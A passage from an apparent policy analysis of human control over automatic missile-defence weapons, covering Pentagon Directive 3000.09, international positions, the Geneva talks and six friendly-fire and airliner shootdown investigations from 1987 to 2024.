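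The change in the permitted targets did not settle whether the clause covers defences against crewed aircraft. The Pentagon's dictionary defines "materiel" broadly enough to include aircraft, so the clause may cover a battery that shoots down a bomber by itself, even though this kills the crew. The 2012 wording was no clearer, because selecting an aircraft as a target is not obviously the same as selecting a human.

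The definition of "operator-supervised" sets the most demanding condition: operators must be able to intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. Read strictly, this rules out a nominal veto. But the clause exists for attacks that leave only seconds to respond, and even a slow sea-skimming missile crosses the whole range of Phalanx in about 5 seconds. The drafters may have imagined an operator stopping a malfunctioning gun after its first bad burst. That reading makes sense if the burst was aimed at clutter, but not if it hit a helicopter, because the unacceptable damage would already have occurred.

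An armed force could satisfy both halves of the clause by using the automatic mode only where a first mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. The directive does not explicitly impose that limit on exempt weapons, but combatant commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon for a purpose outside the exemptions, such as letting it fire by itself at troops on the ground.

The 2023 version of the directive also added a record-keeping requirement. The under secretary responsible for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires a record of the decision that a weapon is exempt, ideally before development and again before fielding. An inquiry could start from that record, although the directive does not specify who must sign it.

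### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both versions use this phrase. The 2023 glossary defines about fifteen other terms but not this one.

In a paper for the 2018 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, US officials described "appropriate" as a flexible term for the level of human judgement required, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. They added that people can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. By this account, a captain who studies the threat, writes a careful engagement rule and switches it on has exercised human judgement over every shot that follows.

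That makes the requirement hard to break. Some surrounding provisions are more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for input. The 2012 version included only the time limit. The 2023 version also requires a display that makes clear, for example, which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

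In 2012, testing and training were supposed to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. Since 2023, they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. The new wording is probably just more realistic, even though it looks weaker. No test can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it, but somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

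The directive also recognises the trade-off between bad shots and missed threats. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. This is the same balance as in the break-even calculation for a veto, but the directive gives no values for the harm from each kind of error.

Human Rights Watch objects that the key terms are still ambiguous and that the directive still allows waivers of the senior reviews. The waiver clause has become slightly looser. In 2012, the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the requirements, except for the legal review, in an urgent case. The 2023 clause omits that exception, although the military departments have a separate duty to carry out legal reviews.

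A flexible standard lets the Pentagon require approval for slow aircraft and only an override for rockets, which a uniform rule could not do. But outsiders cannot tell from the directive which control the Pentagon considers appropriate for each threat.

According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill gives no details of what that judgement would involve. Its requirement that the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress could be more useful, because estimating how often a veto helps requires a record of mistaken shots.

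### The update that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to issue an update of Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but news and web searches have found no reissued directive, so the 2023 text remains the standard for judging official statements. The Pentagon may have finished an update without publicising it.

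The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the new version will contain. The new version must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and respects the chain of command, and it must fit a general policy that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to an override than to an approval step, and nothing in the memorandum would prevent an official from leaving the exemption for defences as it is.

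The memorandum is less helpful on responsibility. The passage that makes commanders and agency heads accountable concerns civil liberties, censorship and unlawful surveillance, not mistaken shots. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. If the rules for automatic defences were placed there, officials could assign responsibility precisely without telling outsiders, which would fall short of acknowledged autonomy.

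Horowitz told Breaking Defense that, apart from the rhetoric, he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". He said the Pentagon had already announced it would update the directive. In the same article, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the deadline tight.

Others want the update to answer specific questions. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, asked how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or harming civilians. An automatic battery is an obvious target, because an enemy who learns its engagement rule could try to make friendly aircraft appear to meet it. Gallego also asked whether adversaries might use such incidents to undermine US access to bases in allied countries. He had not received an answer when he spoke to NOTUS about a week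 after sending the letter.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is also disputed. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would suit missile defence, where the same command software may direct several kinds of launcher. A major change to the software could then need its own review even if the launchers stayed the same.

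A new text will not guarantee that anyone follows it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported in October that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but Directive 3000.09 also relies on monitoring to reveal when a change in the software or the surroundings calls for new tests.

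### "Always in the loop"

While the update was pending, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department states in the existing directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities.

The 2023 directive does not require an operator to approve every shot. It defines weapons that fire without further input from an operator, sets standards for them and exempts some of them from senior review. The phrase "in the loop" does not occur in the text, and Horowitz says the drafters left it out on purpose.

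The official also claimed that the Pentagon keeps a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Whether that is true depends on which decisions count as critical. The claim is true of the decision to switch on the automatic mode, which a person makes. If the critical decision is whether to fire at a particular track, the claim is false for Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode, but it fits the way the US Navy normally uses Aegis, with a human step between detection and launch.

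*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes a second assurance, from a Pentagon official, that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". This could be literally true if "AI" means software that learns from data, because older defences such as Phalanx follow fixed rules that engineers and crews wrote. But a reader who doesn't know about those defences would conclude that no American weapon selects targets by itself, which contradicts the Pentagon's own definitions.

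So the assurances are consistent with the directive only if read narrowly. A spokesperson could avoid the problem by explaining that some defences fire by themselves, that a person decides when they may do so, and that a crew can try to stop them. This would give an adversary no information beyond what is available in the published directive.

The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that lawful use of an AI tool is up to "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. The official is right to exclude the software, which cannot be punished or learn from an inquiry. But the statement puts the operator first and leaves out the manufacturer, the testers and the officials who accepted the test results. If the operator's veto is only nominal, this makes the operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

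In April 2026, the US military revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the process by which commanders decide what to attack, according to Bloomberg, which saw the document. It is unclassified but not public. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and predicts future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

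The doctrine covers much more than defence against incoming missiles. The arrangement it presents as the future of targeting has been available in ships' guns for decades, but using it to choose what to attack would be new. People who fear that automatic defences set a precedent for automatic offence could cite the doctrine as evidence, although it describes the arrangement as one that forces may have to adopt and does not require them to. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revision to lessons from exercises and wargames, among other things, and did not mention existing defences.

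General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has been more candid than the spokespeople. In September 2026 he outlined a plan that moves from full human approval to more automation as the threat accelerates, so a human cannot "always" be in the loop for each shot. Gopalaswamy and Dant responded to this plan.

Golden Dome would probably not qualify for the exemption that covers ships and bases. Defending a whole country is hard to describe as "local defense", and a city is not a military installation. A weapon system with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior review unless an exemption applies. If Golden Dome has a mode in which it selects and engages missiles without further input, three officials should have to approve it before formal development and three before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the requirement. The reviewers could also settle who may move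 Golden Dome from one setting to the next, a question that Gopalaswamy and Dant found unanswered.

### The Netherlands, Britain and the Red Cross

Dutch advisers offered a way to call a person "in the loop" without pretending that the person approves each shot. In 2015, the country's Advisory Council on International Affairs and its advisory committee on international law published a joint report on autonomous weapons. The report placed human control in a "wider loop" that begins well before the weapon fires, in which people choose the kind of target, the weapon, the time and the place, and consider the likely harm to civilians.

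The idea of a wider loop draws attention to decisions that people have time to make. On a ship in mid-ocean, the captain is more likely to exercise judgement during the hour spent preparing the engagement rule than in the last five seconds. But someone decides to use every weapon, so a wide enough loop would always include a human. The idea is a useful standard only if it comes with conditions, such as what the captain must know about air traffic and how soon the decision expires.

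The Dutch advisers also defined autonomous weapons more narrowly than the Pentagon does, counting only those whose attacks people cannot stop once launched. Goalkeeper, a Dutch-made gun similar to Phalanx, would therefore not be autonomous as long as its crew can interrupt it, but the American definition would include it. The advisers' second report on the subject, in 2021, called for both regulation and investment.

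Lord Astor told the British parliament in 2014 that a human must still authorise the release of weapons such as Phalanx. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervision in real time or limits that people set in advance. The ministry acknowledged that real-time supervision can be an unnecessary constraint, and gave the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic weapons faster than a person could react.

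That is close to acknowledged autonomy for one kind of threat. The ministry named a situation, gave the reason and did not claim that somebody would approve the shot. It insisted that humans remain responsible but did not say who would answer for a mistake. British policy on AI and targeting may have changed since 2022, so the statement is a better guide to how openly a government can speak than to what British crews do now.

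The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. It would prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target humans and restrict the rest, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. A gun that fires at mortar rounds under fixed rules would normally be restricted rather than prohibited.

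In 2021 the ICRC proposed restricting autonomous weapons, including by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the area, duration and scale of their use, and keeping them away from civilians. It also proposed that people supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time, which requires an effective override but not human approval of each shot.

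An incoming missile is clearly a military object, and a warship far from land could meet the ICRC's other conditions quite easily. A battery that protects a city could not meet the condition that civilians be absent. The ICRC gives that condition as an example of a possible limit, so a state could argue for an exception where the weapon fires only at projectiles and its crew controls where fragments fall.

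Neither the ICRC's distinction between objects and people nor the American phrase "materiel targets" makes clear how to treat an enemy bomber, which is an object with people inside. A rule written for missile defence would be better if it separated crewed from uncrewed targets.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, its group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the experts did not decide whether the instrument should be legally binding.

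The drafts the group discussed in 2025 called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, along with limits on targets, duration and area, though the elements agreed in 2026 may be worded differently. The draft standard leaves considerable room for defensive weapons. A state could argue that an override and a carefully limited engagement rule are the appropriate control over a gun that has five seconds to fire. That argument would be harder to make for firing on a slow aircraft near an airport, if "context" includes the time available and who might be aboard.

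The conference, which ended early on Saturday 21 November, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate one.

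Much of the argument in Geneva was about whether to use the word "negotiate". Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord. The conference president said some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

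The president also said that the coming work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. This division resembles the ICRC's, and defences against missiles and rockets would presumably be regulated. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, similarly proposes prohibiting weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restricting the others. The second prohibition could cover some missile defences if meaningful control required a person to be able to check each track before the weapon fires.

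These talks are very unlikely to produce a general ban on such defences. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, and many rely on weapons with automatic modes. A more realistic risk for supporters of human control is a text that approves whatever a state considers appropriate. The experts could reduce that risk by asking each state to report which of its defences can fire without approval, against which targets, and who decides when they may do so. States could agree to such reports even if they never agreed on how much human control is enough.

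## Accident investigations

Accident investigators have already had to find out much of what such reports would contain. When a defence shoots at the wrong target, or fails to shoot at the right one, they establish which mode the crew had set, what the system indicated, how much time there was, whether anyone could have prevented the error, and who was responsible. Six cases from 1987 to 2024 allow a comparison, although some have a fuller public record than others.

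### The Stark, whose gun did not fire

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and said the pilot had made a mistake.

The Stark carried Phalanx, but the crew had not set it to fire automatically. They had far more warning than the few seconds a missile takes to cross the gun's range. A US radar aircraft had reported the jet well in advance, and the frigate had tracked it on its own radar. The first Exocet took about two minutes to reach the ship. According to the Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, nobody aboard recognised it as a missile until a lookout saw it seconds before impact.

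Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional attack that resembles the one on the Stark. The destroyer Nitze is sailing near a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea, and its captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission before it fires. When the alarm sounds, the crew has less than 5 seconds before supersonic missiles hit. The permission requirement dooms the ship in her story because nobody could have given permission in time. The Stark's officers had minutes, but they did not expect an Iraqi jet to attack them.

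A gun in automatic mode does not depend on its crew's expectations, so it might have made up for that mistake, but only if the ship had turned, because the frigate's own superstructure blocked the Phalanx in the direction the missiles came from. Leaving the gun in automatic mode throughout the deployment would also have repeatedly risked firing at one of the many friendly and neutral aircraft in the Gulf.

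The Stark is the only one of the six cases in which the error was a missed threat. A veto could not have helped, because there was no shot to stop. The Stark is also the only real example among the six of the harm that is compared with a mistaken shot in the break-even calculation.

### Two airliners shot down by human decision

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew had not set Aegis to engage automatically, and Captain Will Rogers decided to fire.

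Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude correctly. According to the official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, its data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But people in the combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights the ship, reported that it was descending towards them. They also mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, probably because an operator had left an IFF query pointing at the airport after the airliner took off, and it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Fogarty thought that stress, and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit their expectations, might have played a major role.

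The display made the error easier to make. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, someone had to read the altitude from a smaller display, remember it and compare it with a later reading. Fogarty's report recommended changes to the display.

Rogers's three minutes and forty seconds would have been enough for several checks. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the warning. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. So a veto could have worked if it had belonged to someone who did not already believe the aircraft was an F-14.

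Whether Aegis would have done better alone depends on the engagement rule. A rule that required a low or descending track would probably have spared the airliner, but one that relied on the track's identity might not have, because the crew had already entered the wrong identity.

The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 involved much less automation. On 8 January 2020, Iran's air defences were on alert for retaliation after the country had fired ballistic missiles a few hours earlier at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. An operator of a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, fired two missiles at the Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

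The Iranian accident report, published in 2021, attributes the misidentification to a bearing error. The crew had moved their vehicle and had not realigned it with north, so the display was wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without an answer. He had detected the target about 45 seconds before firing, according to the report's timeline. A senior commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that operated the system, had at first said the operator had only ten seconds to decide.

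Iranian procedure required the operator to get permission from his command centre before firing, but nothing physically prevented him from firing without it. If someone else had held a key like the one that disables the launchers on an Aegis ship, he could not have fired alone, and the airliner would have been saved. However, the unit would also have been unable to fire at a real cruise missile while the radio was not working, which is the situation the operator may have thought he was in.

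Bode and Watts argue that automation has given the operators of air defences "minimal but impossibly complex roles". That description fits the Patriot operators better than the Tor operator, who did most of the work himself. A wrong display, a broken radio and the expectation of an attack were enough to make human control fail, even with little automation.

The second Tor missile followed about half a minute after the first. The longer an airliner climbs on a normal departure route, the more evidence an observer has that it is civilian, but nobody used that half minute to stop the second shot.

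### Patriot's two mistakes in Iraq

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. To the Patriot crew, that classification meant a missile was about to hit them, and Hawley notes that the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

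The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, traced the Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile to the classification criteria. The Army had made them broad enough to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The aircraft also failed to answer the IFF query, most likely because its equipment had lost power. The battery was working largely on its own because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to talk to headquarters through another battery.

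Accounts differ on how automatic the engagement was. Hawley attributes both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. But the British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, which suggests that a person did decide. CSET's finding that a person confirmed some of the mistaken engagements also suggests this.

One minute is several times as long as Vice Admiral Cooper said a destroyer captain gets in the Red Sea. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it. A veto could therefore have worked without the crew identifying the aircraft. But a crew who believed the label had good reason not to wait, since a real missile would have destroyed their radar and might have killed them. To refuse, they needed a reason to doubt the display, and their radio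 link to the people who could have given them one was poor.

After this accident, commanders improvised an approval step by keeping launchers in standby. This step failed on 2 April, after interference between radars produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", and the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the director wanted only to prepare and either did not know or forgot in the rush that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

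The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. Its seeker did not find the ballistic missile and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley does not deny that the interceptor's flight gave the director extra time to override, but he calls the board's conclusion hindsight bias. During the flight, the director would have had to realise that an order to get ready had launched a missile and that the missile's target was not real.

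The accident also exposes a weakness in a rule that requires human approval to fire on tracks that might have people aboard but lets the system fire on other tracks unless a human overrides it. The radar measured a speed and trajectory like a ballistic missile's, which would have ruled out a crewed aircraft. The rule would therefore have allowed the battery to fire automatically, and the interceptor would still have hit the F/A-18. A safer rule would also depend on what else is flying near the expected point of interception.

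The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It considered the system's record against ballistic missiles a success, but found that IFF had performed very poorly, that the various air defences did not share a good picture of the airspace, and that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the conditions. The board described crews' use of Patriot as largely automatic and recommended that operators be more involved and have more control.

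It also gave a reason why such accidents were likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while up to 60 Patriot units watched the sky, so batteries had perhaps millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very rare fault could lead to a shootdown.

Hawley's figures give a rough estimate of the share of false targets in the break-even calculation. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, about 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. That share is far above the 4.8 per cent at which a fairly weak veto breaks even, and would support the Defense Science Board's recommendation. But with so few engagements, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The count also leaves out any targets that crews declined to engage.

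### The Gettysburg and the aircraft it was protecting

On the night of 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. This appears to be the most recent shootdown that an official investigation describes in enough detail for this comparison. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed the other jet by one or two aircraft lengths.

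TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the investigation found the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him. Public accounts do not give the Aegis setting, but this finding implies that a person ordered the engagement.

The Gettysburg's crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles. Yemen's Houthi forces had been attacking the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles that night, sooner than the crew had expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

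Several systems that should have corrected this belief were not working properly. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening and was unreliable even when it worked. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.

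The crew of the Vincennes misreported data that Aegis had right, whereas the crew of the Gettysburg trusted equipment that was giving them incomplete data and read too much into the absence of a friendly reply. An operator who knew that IFF was unreliable would have had good reason to hesitate. A veto therefore depends on fault reports reaching the person who holds it, as well as on the display.

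In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO commentary, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes several missed chances to object. One operator had received a positive IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, but the crew mislabelled the aircraft when the radar detected it again. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier said over the radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough. Eyer wrote before the investigation was complete and relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the published findings, but they are consistent with TWZ's report that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

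Eyer also describes an automatic veto. Aegis sends an encrypted IFF query before any launch and will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. He says a software fault blocked some replies, so the veto did not work. If he is right, the human check and the machine check failed partly for the same reason.

The admiral's staff could overrule the captain under what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. The superior's override applies to a person instead of a weapon. Air Force Times reports that at 11.25 p.m. a lawyer on the staff noticed friendly symbols at the supposed missile's location, and that someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer on the carrier gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

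The second launch came about a minute after the first, so to prevent it, somebody would have had to understand the first mistake and pass on an order within that minute. Five minutes was far too slow for a ship under attack.

### Who took the blame

Only some of these cases fit the moral crumple zone. The clearest is that of the Patriot tactical director. The Army's board recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for not aborting the interceptor. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged.

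The captain of the Gettysburg is a more difficult case. He had the authority to refuse, and investigators thought he could have understood the equipment faults and allowed for them. But they also wrote that earlier decisions, "both in and beyond his control", had constrained him. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess the risks that had built up in the group, including a lack of practice together. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

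It is unclear what punishment followed. Air Force Times reports that the captain was relieved of his post in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy told reporters that it had taken action against those involved but redacted the details. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the penalties matched each person's control over the outcome.

The Navy's public explanation also concentrated on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention the faulty IFF or data link. Yet one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships, and another said the service had spent more than $55 million fixing defects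 in Aegis since the accident. According to Eyer, the Navy's engineering command had delivered the software without telling the crew about known faults in it.

This gives only limited support to the claim that an operator's presence shields designers from scrutiny, because the Navy did investigate the software and pay to correct it. Nobody seems to have used the captain's role to hide the defect after the aircraft was lost. But the public can see a judgement on the captain's conduct and none on the conduct of the officials who accepted the software.

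The Vincennes case does not fit the pattern. Fogarty's investigation recommended no punishment for Rogers, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a proposed letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. After the attack on the Stark, by contrast, the Navy reprimanded the captain and the officer in charge of the combat information centre, although Sharp had recommended courts martial.

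One possible explanation is that a navy treats errors that hurt its own people more severely than errors that hurt foreigners. The Stark and Gettysburg cases are consistent with this, as is the contrast between the Vincennes and Flight 752, which carried many Iranians and whose loss led to protests in Iran. In 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the commander of the Tor unit to 13 years in prison and nine others to shorter terms. Canada's forensic examination had concluded in 2021 that the operator probably decided on his own to fire, but it also faulted senior Iranian officials for keeping the airspace open to airliners while expecting an attack.

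If that explanation is right, who takes the blame depends less on the approval step than on who died and who runs the inquiry. Six cases are too few to establish this, but they suggest that removing the step would not reliably protect operators from blame, and that keeping it does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable to the victims.

### Wrong shots that somebody may have stopped

All these investigations followed a loss. Bode and Watts also chose four types of air defence system because those systems had been involved in shootdowns. This is a sensible way to study how control fails, but it cannot show how often control works. If operators refuse to fire at an airliner, there is no shootdown to investigate, and they may never learn that they were right.

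The number of shootdowns therefore reveals little about the quality of the veto. If the computer nominates $N_F$ false targets and the person stops a share $h$ of those shots, the expected number of mistaken shots is

$$S = N_F\,(1-h)$$

Two mistaken shots could mean that the computer nominated two false targets and the crews stopped neither, or that it nominated 200 and the crews stopped 198. The accident record would look the same in both cases, even though the veto would be worthless in the first and indispensable in the second.

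Clear public examples of an operator stopping an Aegis or Patriot system from firing at the wrong aircraft are hard to find. The most promising involves the Gettysburg. According to Task & Purpose, the ship tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, and Air Force Times describes this jet as another target. Somebody may have refused the shot or recognised the mistake after the first two shots, or the ship may have run out of time before the cease-fire. Without knowing why the ship did not fire, we cannot count the incident as a successful veto.

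It is also unclear whether the crew stopped the second missile. The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated before impact", which might mean that they aborted it. But the pilot of the targeted jet, who had switched on his afterburners to escape, saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed behind him. Air Force Times reports that the missile exploded in the water, while TWZ reports that it crashed there. None of these reports credits an operator with stopping it.

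Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot "close calls" during the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode and the computer misclassified tracks. Crews may have correctly vetoed some of these engagements, but Hawley does not describe how they ended. The captain of the Sides judged Flight 655 correctly, but he was deciding for his own ship and did not stop the Vincennes from firing.

Armed forces could fill this gap without waiting for another accident. Battery and ship computers already record tracks and orders, so investigators could sample cancelled engagements and find out what each target was. The sample would have to include correct refusals, wrong refusals of real threats, and cases where the target disappeared before anyone decided, because successful vetoes alone would make the human veto look more reliable than it is, just as shootdowns alone would make it look less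 reliable.

### The six cases side by side

The table gives the best available answers for each case. The times are not directly comparable, because some measure how long a person had to decide and others measure how long a threat was in the air.

| Case | Setting | What the crew believed | Time | Could a veto have worked? | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Phalanx not in automatic mode | The Iraqi jet would not attack | About 2 minutes of missile flight | No, the error was a failure to fire | The captain and another officer received reprimands |
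| Vincennes, 1988 | A person ordered the shot | A fighter was descending; Aegis data had it climbing | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Yes, with an independent check | Nobody received a formal punishment |
| Tornado, 2003 | Accounts differ; the crew appears to have decided | An anti-radiation missile was approaching | About 1 minute | Probably, if the crew had waited | The British board criticised criteria, training and communications |
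| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, with launchers in standby until the order to "ready" | A ballistic missile was approaching | Unclear | Yes, before the order; disputed after launch | The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |
| Flight 752, 2020 | A person fired without the required permission | A hostile target was approaching | About 45 seconds by the official timeline | Yes, if a physical lock had enforced the permission | A court imprisoned the unit's commander and nine others |
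| Gettysburg, 2024 | A person appears to have ordered the shots | Cruise missiles were approaching | Unclear for the first shot; about 1 minute between launches | Yes, had warnings reached the captain | Investigators faulted the captain; the Navy redacted penalties |

In at least three of the five mistaken shootdowns, somebody outside the group that decided to fire had better information or could have supplied it. People on the Sides had judged the airliner correctly, Patriot headquarters had a wider view of the airspace than the isolated battery, and people on the Truman knew that their own jets were returning. Giving one of those people a fast and reliable way to stop a launch would probably have done more to prevent these shootdowns than giving the person at the console another ten seconds with the same display.

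## Studies of crews and systems in service

Accident investigations examine crews when something has gone wrong. Finding out whether operators can use a veto on ordinary days requires watching crews at work for years, and few people who have done so have published what they saw. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for decades, is an exception. He calls his account "a mostly personal story", and it counts as expert testimony because he describes no sample of crews and gives hardly any measurements. He also says he is less optimistic about automated weapons than he once was.

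### Why watching Patriot is harder than it looks

Before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, Hawley took part in studies for its development. The results suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary air threats because its rules were "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The operator's job is to step in when such a situation arises, often after many hours without having to intervene.

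He thinks people do this badly, even though they have less to do from moment to moment. A more automated system has more components, so the operator has more status indications to follow, and staying alert while nothing happens is mentally tiring. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked for help with what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The panic comes from having to work out what is going on before deciding anything. Operators who have only been watching notice a problem later and take longer to act on it, and over the years they lose the skills they would need to take over.

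The war in Iraq illustrates how rarely crews face a real missile attack. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot batteries faced only nine ballistic missile attacks they might have been expected to counter during the first 30 days. Dozens of Patriot units were on watch, so many crews probably never had a real missile to shoot at and spent the month watching their own side's aircraft.

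### How crews came to trust it

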